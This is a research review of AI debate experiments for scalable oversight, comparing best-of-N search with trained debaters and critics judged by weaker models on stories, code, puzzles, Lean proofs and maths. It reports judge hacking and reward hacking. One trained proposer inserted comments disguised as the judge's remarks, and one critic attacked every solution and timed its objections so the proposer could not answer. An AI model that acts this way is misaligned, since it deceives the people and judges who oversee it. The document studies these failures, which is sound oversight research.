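The line about Paul frowning would have supplied that evidence. It names Paul and shows him reacting to someone else's work and worrying about meat. At fourteen words, it would have fitted easily within the limit. The honest debater had little reason to quote it in the first round, because nobody had yet disputed who said what. It did have a reason in the next two rounds, and if this debate used best-of-16 like those in the main trial, it had 32 more drafts in which to quote the line.

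In another printed debate, the honest debater found evidence against the false answer. The question is about Teena, who goes on a hike with her friend Eddie, and the false answer is that he teaches her about isotopes on the way. The debater defending that answer quoted a real explanation by Eddie as though he had given it on the hike. In the next round, the honest debater quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is, and said this happened over dinner after the hike. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

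The mother's question doesn't mention dinner, so the judge still had to trust the honest debater's account of the scene. Prose helped the honest side use its evidence in this example, which qualifies the result of the quotation experiment.

### Why later rounds added little

In the tournament experiments, extra rounds didn't make model judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues think that the debater arguing for the false answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as the debate continues, and that an honest debater with better recall of the useful lines would offset this.

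The preference model's scores seem to contradict this, since they moved towards the honest side in later rounds. GPT-4-Turbo may have become more confident in answers it would have chosen anyway, which would raise the scores without changing accuracy.

The debaters also needed separate instructions for each round. Without them, they often repeated their arguments or built up their own side instead of attacking the opponent's. Best-of-N can select a rebuttal only if some of the drafts contain one, so the instructions probably did more than the selection to produce rebuttals here. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a control to measure what the replies add, in which the judge reads both sides' arguments without any exchange between them.

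### Never written, or written and discarded

An honest debater that used best-of-16 for three rounds wrote 48 drafts, any of which could have included the decisive line. If each draft independently had a 5% chance of containing it, all 48 would miss it 9% of the time. With a 1% chance, all 48 would miss it 62% of the time. So when the line never appears in the debate, either the debater almost never writes it on that question or the preference model scores other drafts higher.

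Settling which it was would require the rejected drafts. Khan and colleagues released their code and the dataset from the human experiments, but they describe that dataset as transcripts and human judgements and don't mention the rejected drafts. They also write that after selection the other candidates "are discarded", so the rejected drafts don't seem to be in the released data.

The critique-and-refinement results suggest that finding the decisive line was at least part of the problem. The critic reads the story, and its prompt makes pointing out better quotations its most important task. If it often found decisive lines, the method should have helped more, but sixteen critiques gave GPT-4-Turbo no measurable gain in win rate over a single draft. This evidence is indirect because the model that chose among the critiques hadn't read the story and may have passed over the best one.

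The released transcripts allow a partial test because the software generated a new debate for every judge, giving each of the 47 questions about ten independent debates. If the honest debater missed the decisive line in one debate on a question but quoted it in another, GPT-4-Turbo can find the line and the preference model can select it, so more samples or a different selection rule might help. If the line appears in none of the debates, GPT-4-Turbo may never find it, or the preference model may reject it every time.

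Khan and colleagues found that combining several judges' verdicts on the same question raised accuracy. They did not determine whether this mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or made up for what honest debaters had missed.

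## Searching both sides of the debate in coding, puzzle and proof tasks

Khan and colleagues discarded the rejected drafts, but Arcadia Alignment kept and scored every branch of its debates. It also let both sides search. The proposer looks for a solution that survives criticism, and the critic looks for the most damaging criticism.

The judge in these tasks is a weaker model than the debaters, but no text is hidden from it. A refutation might be an input on which the program prints the wrong number, a grid cell that breaks the puzzle's rule, or a proof step that doesn't follow.

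### Scoring every branch

For each question, the software builds a tree:

1. The debater model writes 50 solutions.
2. As critic, it writes 50 critiques of each solution, or 2,500 in all.
3. As proposer again, it writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, or 50,000 in all.
4. The judge reads each finished debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

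The search then works backwards from the scores. For each critique, it favours the rebuttals that score highest, because the proposer's goal is a "yes". For each solution, it favours the critiques that leave the lowest score. Each solution's value is then the judge's expected score after an attack and a defence of the chosen strength. Finally, the search favours the solutions with the highest values. Proposer accuracy is the total probability that the search gives to correct solutions.

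With unlimited search and no rebuttals, the proposer would pick the solution *a* that achieves

max over *a* of (min over *c* of J(*a*, *c*))

where *c* is a critique and J is the judge's score. This is the counterpart, for a judge with probabilities, of the "there is a statement that survives every reply" formula in the original debate proposal. With limited search, the software uses the rank formula for best-of-n at each level, with the ranking reversed for the critic. It can therefore turn the search up or down for solutions, critiques and rebuttals separately without drawing new samples. Every solution faces 50 real attacks, whereas drafts in the 2024 tournament faced only a stock opponent line.

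### A tree small enough to work by hand

Suppose the pool contains one wrong program and one correct one, and the judge, without seeing a critique, scores the wrong one 0.90 and the correct one 0.80. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Best-of-2 draws twice from the pool with replacement and keeps the higher-scoring program, so searching against the judge alone picks the wrong program 75% of the time. Proposer accuracy falls from 50% to 25%, while the average score rises from 0.85 to 0.875.

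Now the critic writes two critiques of each program. The wrong program scores 0.10 after a critique that names an input on which it fails, and 0.60 after a vague one. The correct program scores 0.50 after one critique and 0.70 after the other. If the critic doesn't search, each critique is equally likely, so the wrong program scores 0.35 on average and the correct one 0.60. Best-of-2 over programs now picks the correct one 75% of the time.

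If the critic also uses best-of-2, it lands on the harsher critique three times in four:

- wrong program: 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.225
- correct program: 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.55

Both values fall, but the correct program still ranks higher, so accuracy stays at 75% while the proposer's win rate drops from 54% to 47%. Critic search can raise or lower accuracy, but only by changing the order of the solutions.

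| What the critic finds | Scores left by the two critiques (wrong program; correct program) | Values without critic search (wrong; correct) | Values with a best-of-2 critic (wrong; correct) | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failing input, and the other critique also does some damage | 0.10, 0.60; 0.50, 0.70 | 0.35; 0.60 | 0.225; 0.55 | 75% → 75% |
| A failing input, but the other critique is useless | 0.10, 0.90; 0.40, 0.50 | 0.50; 0.45 | 0.30; 0.425 | 25% → 75% |
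| No failing input, but a convincing false charge against the correct program | 0.40, 0.50; 0.05, 0.95 | 0.45; 0.50 | 0.425; 0.275 | 75% → 25% |

The outcome in the last row can happen because the critic benefits from convincing the judge, whether or not its criticism is true. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbids the critic from conceding, so even a correct solution gets 50 attacks.

### The sample and the cost

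The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model. The 28 questions came from three collections. Ten were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Others were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The rest were miniF2F theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

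One question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500, so all 28 questions cost roughly $14,000. Judging cost about $3 a question. Each further round multiplies the number of calls, so this method soon becomes too expensive for deeper debates.

To leave room for improvement, Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, which means one to four correct answers. Even if the model solves a question only one time in eight, a pool of 50 solutions contains about six correct ones, so search over solutions nearly always had a correct one to find. That would not be guaranteed on randomly chosen questions. The filter doesn't test whether the critic can find the errors in the incorrect solutions.

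The researchers also tested 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The results were similar, with a larger gain from rebuttals on ARC-AGI. They found the same broad pattern with two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b, so the results are less likely to depend on one model's quirks. However, 28 or 30 questions are too few to measure small effects, and the researchers didn't test how sensitive the results are to the debaters' prompts.

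### What each round did to accuracy

| Task | Search over solutions against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal as well | Debate against extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | win rate up, accuracy down | win rate down, accuracy up | accuracy up further | debate better |
| ARC-AGI-1 | accuracy up about 20 points | accuracy up | accuracy up further | debate better |
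| miniF2F in Lean | signs of judge hacking | win rate down, accuracy up | win rate up, accuracy down | extra thinking better |

On LiveCodeBench, searching harder against the judge alone led to judge hacking, and a critic reversed this without any search of its own.

The results differed on the puzzles, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the judge can see the example grids that a proposed rule for an ARC puzzle has to reproduce, whereas it is harder to tell from a program's code whether it passes hidden tests.

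On the Lean proofs, rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This may be because the prompts tell the critic to look for lemmas that don't exist in Mathlib, Lean's library of proven results, and tell the proposer to answer with the lemma's real name and form. A judge with no access to the library has to settle that dispute from memory, so it may believe the last confident claim. Judges in the 2024 tournament had similar trouble with prose that contained no quotations.

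The gains from longer debates might come from the extra tokens alone. To test this, the team generated new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest transcript of solution, critique and rebuttal. The extra thinking raised accuracy on all three tasks, but on two of them, searching against the judge alone still overfitted. Debate did better than the extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, while the Lean proofs seemed mainly to need more thinking. The control matches the length of one debate but not the thousands of critiques and rebuttals that the search goes through for each question, so it can't show that debate is the best use of the whole budget.

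Another possible weakness is that the judge gives a one-word verdict without reasoning first. On LiveCodeBench, the team let the Qwen judge reason and sampled it eight times per transcript to estimate a score. The only considerable change was higher proposer accuracy when there was no critic. Some of the judge hacking therefore came from the judge answering without reasoning, but the critic and rebuttal rounds helped more than letting the judge reason.

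### Whether searching for harsher critiques helps

Adding a critic made a clear difference, but searching over its critiques had almost no effect. On all three tasks, proposer accuracy with a best-of-10 critic and with an unsearched critic differed by no more than the margin of error, and searching over rebuttals also made no difference beyond that margin. On LiveCodeBench, critic search seemed noisy or slightly harmful without rebuttals, and mildly helpful with rebuttals once the proposer searched heavily.

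The team checked this apparent gain with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. They resampled the questions, then the solutions to each question, then the critiques of each solution, and compared the critic with and without search on the same resamples. The 95% intervals were too wide to tell whether the gain was real.

They were wide partly because best-of-n relies on fewer items in the pool as n grows. For a pool of size K, the effective number of samples is roughly

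K(2n − 1)/n²

which turns 50 critiques into about ten at n = 10 and about five at n = 20. If the critic searches lightly, it barely changes the order of the solutions, so there is little to detect. If it searches hard, the effect may be larger, but so is the noise. There is also a ceiling. If 40% of solutions are correct, two random draws contain a correct one only 64% of the time, so no critic, however good, can raise a best-of-2 proposer above 64%.

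Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the results don't settle whether critic search is useful, unnecessary or harmful. It suggests that critic search may start to help once the proposer has learned to get wrong solutions past an ordinary critic, a point the experiments didn't reach. A critic without search might do worse in training, where a proposer can learn that critic's weak spots over many updates.

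### Two critics and their arithmetic

The effect of critic search varied by problem, which the overall average doesn't show. Search improved accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, and there the critic was better at working out a numerical counterexample in the stronger critiques. Search reduced accuracy on the problem abc374_e. The team printed critiques from one problem where search helped and one where it hurt.

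The problem where search helped is arc185_d. (The label comes from a programming contest and has nothing to do with the ARC puzzles.) A tree has N arms, each with M vertices, joined at a centre. A walker starts at the centre, moves to a random neighbour at each step and paints every vertex it reaches. The program must print the expected number of steps until the whole tree is painted. The proposer's program uses the formula

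N × M × (N × M + N − 1)

and a comment in the code shows why. It gives 20 for the sample input N = 2, M = 2, which is correct.

The correct formula follows from a short argument. The walker takes M² steps on average to get from the centre to the tip of some arm, and M² to get back. Each tip is equally likely, so it visits tips N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) times on average before it has seen them all, and it needn't return after the last visit. The total is

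M² × (2N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) − 1)

For a single arm, both formulas give M². For two arms, the correct answer is 5M², but the program prints 4M² + 2M. These agree only at M = 2, the value in the sample.

| | Weaker critique | Stronger critique |
|---|---|---|
| Input it tries | N = 2, M = 1 | N = 2, M = 1 |
| What the program prints | 6 | 6 |
| The critic's own answer | 6 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 5 |
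| The critic's conclusion | the program is right on this input | the program is wrong on this input |
| Judge's probability that the program is correct | 0.59 | 0.0 |

Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The input does refute the program, whose output of 6 is wrong, but the critic's answer of 4 is wrong too. The weaker critic also made a mistake on this input, and its wrong answer happened to match the program's output. It ended with another real counterexample, without working out the correct answer. It noted that the program prints 48 for N = 3, M = 2 and that the true answer was almost certainly different. The true answer is 40.

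The judge's score fell to zero because of a wrong number from the critic. The verdict was still right, since a judge that did the sum would get 5 and also reject the program, and a careful reader could check the refutation. But this judge answers in one word and probably trusted the critic's figure. If the program had correctly printed 5, the same mistake would have let the critic present a counterexample to a correct program just as confidently. Search that selects for low scores would pick that false counterexample as readily as a true one.

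In abc374_e, each stage of a production line can use two kinds of machine, and the program must find the largest output that a budget allows. The proposer's program searches for the cheapest mix of machines for a given output by comparing two mixes and discarding part of the range. This works only if the cost falls steadily to its lowest point and then rises. Machines can't be bought in fractions, so the cost can zigzag, and the program may discard the cheapest mix.

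The strongest critique correctly describes this flaw. It then works through two numerical examples, miscalculates some of the costs in both, and concludes that the program handles both correctly, although it had presented one of them as a concrete failing case. It ends with the claim that a failing case could be built.

A small counterexample has one stage, a budget of 3 and two machines, one that makes 6 units for 3 and one that makes 4 units for 1. Three of the cheaper machines make 12 units for 3, so the correct answer is 12, but the program prints 8. When it checks whether 9 units are affordable, the costs with zero, one, two and three cheaper machines are 6, 4, 5 and 3. It compares one machine with two and, because 4 is less than 5, discards three. It therefore calculates the cost of 9 units as 4, which is over budget, and never reaches 12.

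The refutation was simple enough to check by hand, and the critic had already described the flaw that leads to it, but neither the best-of-10 critique nor the strongest critique in the pool contained it. Without a failing input, the harshest critique of a wrong program may count against it no more than the harshest false charge counts against a correct one, as in the last row of the invented example. That would explain why critic search lowered accuracy on this problem.

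Hidden reasoning might have helped on both problems. The team turned it off to save money, and noticed that critics often started attacking before they knew where the flaw was. They would name several flaws, withdraw each one, and sometimes find a real one too late to persuade the judge. A critic that could do its arithmetic in private would probably find more refutations and make fewer mistakes, and a proposer with hidden reasoning could defend correct solutions better. So the weak effect of critic search may apply mainly to critics that have to reason aloud.

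### Averaging critiques against picking the harshest

Even without search, the critic in this experiment does more than a single critique could, because the software averages the judge's score over all 50 critiques of each solution. A follow-up comment by Pfau in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* separates this averaging from the search for the harshest critique. He used the same number of critiques in two ways, either averaging the judge's scores or picking the critique that left the lowest score. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with both a critique and a rebuttal.

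The invented tree shows why averaging critiques helps. If the judge read only one random critique of each program, the wrong program would score higher a quarter of the time, when it drew its vague critique (0.60) and the correct program drew its harsher one (0.50). Averaging gives the wrong program 0.35 and the correct one 0.60, so the correct program always ranks first. Arcadia Alignment reports that a prompted critic is enough, but this applies to the average of many prompted critiques. A single critique per solution would be a much noisier guide.

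Pfau was surprised by the size of the gain, about 20 points over simple majority voting, because other recent work had found that voting did as well as more elaborate consensus methods. He suggests there may be a continuum between methods that pool answers and methods that resemble debate.

His result also suggests that on most questions the useful objections turned up in many of the critiques or in none, because picking the harshest critique seldom beat averaging. If many questions had rare refutations, it should have. Suppose one critique in 50 contains a working counterexample that takes the judge's score to zero, and the other 49 leave it at 0.60. Averaging lowers the solution's value only to 0.588, while best-of-10 picks the counterexample 18% of the time and lowers the value to 0.49 on average. Noise in the harshest-critique estimates may also have hidden some gain.

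### When a critic is worth having

Averaging weak objections helps little if the critic can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied what a critic needs, but did not use best-of-N search. In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had found no meaningful gain from debate over consultancy, and on their coding benchmark the judge did significantly better without the debaters' speeches.

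Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal then moved to harder tasks in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model writes a solution. A critic, which is a copy of that model, reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree, and the two then argue for two rounds. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers mainly compared debate with open consultancy. They also tested versions in which the judge sees only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening speech.

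The researchers dropped several benchmarks because the answer labels were often wrong. In one, BigCodeBench, the debate transcripts revealed mismatches between the problem descriptions and the tests. In such cases, a critic's refutation of a program may be right even if the program passes the tests.

The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table gives the scores, including those for the mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

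| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
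| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and ARC-AGI-2, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points for the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen pairs, but had no measurable advantage for the other two pairs. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points because consultancy improved. Running two consultants on code, which doubled consultancy's compute, didn't close the gap. For the three pairs that gained, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it approved stayed about the same.

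In the maths rows, the measured benefit of debate depends on the comparison. With the gpt-oss pair, full debate beats consultancy by six points but does no better than showing the judge the solution alone. The consultant's speeches made the judge less accurate, and adding the critic only reversed that loss.

Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that some pairs gained on code and ARC-AGI-2 and others didn't because of whether the critic classifies solutions better than a judge that sees only the solution. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better. In all five pairs, the critic's model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage isn't enough. The researchers drew the hypothesis from the same five pairs it explains.

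They add that the judge has to check the critic's claims. They reviewed the transcripts behind correct verdicts and found that judges in the pairs that gained did their own checking 78–100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates, where it mostly summarised what each side had said.

Elasky and colleagues are less sure about this in the later write-up. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge caught 87.5% of cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong, and they now think much of the benefit comes from judges rubber-stamping a better critic. The questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop. But the review counted checking only in correct verdicts, so it couldn't show what judges did when the critic misled them. A judge that follows its critic does well while the critic is honest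 and competent, but gives no protection against a critic that searches for the most damaging false charge.

In reply to that write-up, Julian Michael, who has worked on earlier debate experiments, worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Consultancy makes judges approve more solutions, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when judges are guessing. The researchers calculated that random judges with the same approval rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy on code with the larger Qwen pair, so lopsidedness explains about one point of a 14-point gap. Debate's gains in plain accuracy were smaller but still clear, at 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code.

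Michael also objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the set-up amounts to a grader with extra scaffolding. The researchers accept that it isn't adversarial. That may explain why their results on rebuttals differ from Arcadia Alignment's. In their experiments, full debate and debate with only the critic's opening gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time on the pairs that gained. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal raised accuracy on code and ARC puzzles. Arcadia Alignment's critic has to attack even correct solutions, so the proposer has false charges to answer. A critic that may agree makes fewer false charges, which leaves less for a rebuttal to correct. Running both kinds of critic on the same questions would test this, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

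## How trained debaters compare with searched ones

Researchers ran most of the search experiments to estimate the effects of training while using less compute than training would. Several teams have now trained debaters by rewarding them for winning verdicts, so those estimates can be checked.

### The case for search as a stand-in

One reader of the tournament study was surprised that its debaters became more persuasive without any training, and expected the result to generalise less for that reason. The researchers replied in online discussion that best-of-N closely approximates reinforcement learning, at least in moderate amounts, and that real training would apply much more optimisation and produce a wider spread of Elo ratings.

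There is a mathematical reason to expect a resemblance. Suppose a training method rewards a model for the judge's score and penalises it, with strength β, for its KL distance from the starting model. For a single question, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Best-of-N also multiplies each argument's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score, although that factor depends on the argument's rank. Under either method, an argument that the starting model would never write stays at zero. But the formula describes one question at a time, and a real training run adjusts one network on thousands of questions together.

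Arcadia Alignment considered the objection that best-of-N on a question uses only about as many samples as one training step, and nobody trains a model for one step. The team answers that a training step uses its samples to make a small change to the weights, which barely moves the win rate, whereas search shows directly the direction in which the samples would push the model. It argues that search applies enough pressure because the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points as N grew, and ten samples were sometimes enough to cause judge hacking. It concludes that success under search is "necessary but not sufficient" for success in training.

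This evidence shows that search pushes hard, but it can't show that training would push in the same direction.

### Training on the hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic tested best-of-N sampling on its debaters before training them with reinforcement learning. The debaters, described in a progress update that year, were fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 that argued over QuALITY stories the judge couldn't see. Each wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The team ran best-of-N against a stock opponent line to approximate the reward that debaters would get in self-play training. Ratings rose steadily with N, so the team went ahead with the training.

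Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, as search did, and the two gains added up. After 50 steps of training, debaters still improved when they could choose among several drafts. But the team saw no strong link between the debaters' ratings and judge accuracy. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over the same 50 steps when the team trained the judge on questions with known answers. A judge trained on the questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%.

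In preliminary work in 2024, NYU's Alignment Research Group combined best-of-N sampling with training, varying N and the amount of training to get debaters of different skill. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then published a full study of training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, first on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters and then with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts.

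The pairs of texts came from branching debates. On each of the chosen side's turns, the model wrote two speeches, and the software continued the debate from each. A debate had two rounds, so this produced one pair in the first round, two in the second, and four finished debates. The judge read all four, and each speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the chosen side across the debates that contained it. One pass over both sides of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs, and the researchers made two passes.

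Training on each pair of speeches is in effect a best-of-2 search whose result stays in the model. Training also favors better speeches about as strongly as search does. If the judge ends up 70% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the training target under the researchers' settings multiplies the odds of writing the better speech, relative to the worse one, by about four. Best-of-16 multiplies the odds of the very best argument, relative to one at the 90th percentile, by about five. The main difference is that training also changes what the model writes about other stories.

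The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its matches against the model that had only learned from transcripts. That is an advantage of about 270 Elo points, compared with the roughly 215 that GPT-3.5-Turbo gained from sixteen drafts in the tournament. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Arnesen and colleagues counted a win when the judge's average confidence over both sides of a question was above 50%, so a small but consistent advantage raises the win rate more.

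Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters trained, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters were not rewarded for judge accuracy, and the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, was not trained on their debates. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. GPT-4o, with no training as a judge, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did (correlation 0.98), so they probably hadn't just learned to suit one judge.

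Consultants given the same kind of training became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. By the end of training they quoted about 70% fewer words, a barely significant drop, and 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. GPT-4o's verdicts on the consultants matched the trained judge's much less closely (correlation 0.51).

In the tournament, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, whereas here it stayed flat. Differences between the judges may explain this. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained, while the fine-tuned judge sided with the fully trained consultant only about half the time. When the consultant's win rate w is about half, the upper limit on accuracy, 1.5 − w, is about 100%, so accuracy doesn't have to fall.

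The study also has the best controls for what an exchange of arguments adds. The figures below are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who argues for a randomly assigned answer | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, in separate transcripts whose scores the researchers average | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side in one transcript | 75% |
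| A debate in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Judges are nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single consultant, and seven of those points come from hearing both cases without any reply. The other two may not come from refutation either, because the consultants in the table had trained without an opponent and may have presented worse evidence than the debaters. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, gave verdicts as accurate as two-round debates.

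Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the debaters' refutations had little effect on the judge, though they did find passages that look like refutation. In one debate over why a family is travelling, one side quotes the grandfather's remark about having made a hundred million dollars, and the other answers that this was his personal grievance and not the family's purpose. A judge who doesn't have access to the story can't tell which reading is right.

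On this task, search and training have similar effects. Debaters that win more also quote more, judges become somewhat more accurate, and the gain seems to come more from better support for the true answer than from refutation of the false one. The exception is Anthropic's 2023 runs, in which debaters became more persuasive but judges showed no clear gain in accuracy.

### Training a proposer and a critic on mathematics

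The story debates assign each debater an answer, unlike most uses of a language model. The newer runs have one copy of the model solve a maths problem and another criticise the solution, much as Arcadia Alignment did with programs. These runs also hide nothing from the judge.

In the most thorough of these studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts provide the reward. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the debater at the start, but the debater soon overtook it.

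The proposer and critic each reason in private before writing. The judge then reads the solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. At each step, the software picks one turn of the debate, samples several versions of it, and plays each one out to a verdict, sampling every later turn once. The model learns from the differences in reward between these versions.

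The researchers compared this with training the proposer on the judge's votes with no critic, and with training it on the true answers. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was:

- 72.6% with the judge alone;
- 74.7% with a critic;
- 77.3% with the true answers.

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's votes and the true answers. The two-point gain is less certain than it looks. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different critic settings and three runs without a critic, and had only one run with the true answers.

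After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic even as the reward kept rising, but it stayed near its peak with one. The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and 0 when it accepts right and wrong solutions equally often. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. This difference matters because debate is meant for tasks with no answer key, where nobody could tell when to stop training.

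As a shortcut, the proposer without a critic added comments to its solutions disguised as remarks by the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Proposers that faced a critic didn't develop this habit, although they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

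The team also tried to protect the judge without a critic. In one attempt, they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, which led to judge hacking even sooner. This need not contradict the NYU controls, where seeing two cases side by side accounted for much of the benefit. The NYU consultants argued for opposite answers and were not trained on side-by-side verdicts. Two solutions to one maths problem can share the same mistake, and a proposer rewarded for winning the comparison can learn whatever makes the judge prefer its solution.

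### What the critics learned

The critic in these runs learned mainly to point out skipped or unjustified steps, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble over the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

The judge has to rule on the final answer, and a skipped step, though a flaw, doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Showing that usually means working out the correct answer, which Kenton and colleagues say makes the critic's task harder than the theory of debate assumes. A critic that penalises gaps may still help by reducing the reward for sloppy solutions, whether or not they are correct.

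The critic's default instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it earned reward only for votes against the proposer. The proposer also learned to ignore its instructions when the researchers told it to give wrong answers, and it reached a similar peak accuracy.

The researchers had to control length by hand, as in the tournament. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, so they penalised critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters leads to judge hacking unless something restrains them. They also regret the limits, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

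They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the restraint was weaker. That team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Proposer accuracy rose, and debate's results fell between those of training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. But in the longer version of the debate, after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique and argue against it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

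Proposer accuracy kept rising even as the judge got worse. This was possible because the training software compares several solutions to the same problem and rewards those that score above their average. Suppose a correct solution would score 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6. If the critic takes 0.5 off both, they score 0.4 and 0.1, but the gap is unchanged, so the proposer gets the same training signal. As in the search trees, a critic does harm only if it lowers the scores of correct solutions more than those of wrong ones.

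These runs on MATH are early evidence because the published curves come from a single random seed, and the team worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, debate and the other methods performed about equally well, and the critic's false objections took longer to appear.

Kenton and colleagues think that the Qwen model had nearly mastered this dataset before training, both as a solver and as a critic, and that the other team had to cap the model's reasoning at 768 tokens to leave it room to improve. That could also explain the critic's behaviour, since a critic that already finds most real errors can win more votes only by attacking correct solutions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) considers both sets of runs and still lists exploitation of judges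 as an open problem.

### Where search and training agree and where they clash

| Question | Search | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Does a proposer hack a judge when there is no critic? | yes on code, with signs of it on Lean proofs, but not on ARC puzzles | yes on maths, after an early rise in accuracy |
| Does adding a critic help? | yes on all three tasks | yes on maths, and accuracy holds up for longer |
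| Does improving the critic help? | no measurable gain | probably, since frozen critics did no better than none |
| Does a rebuttal help? | on code and puzzles, but not on Lean proofs | with a weakened judge, but not with the standard one |

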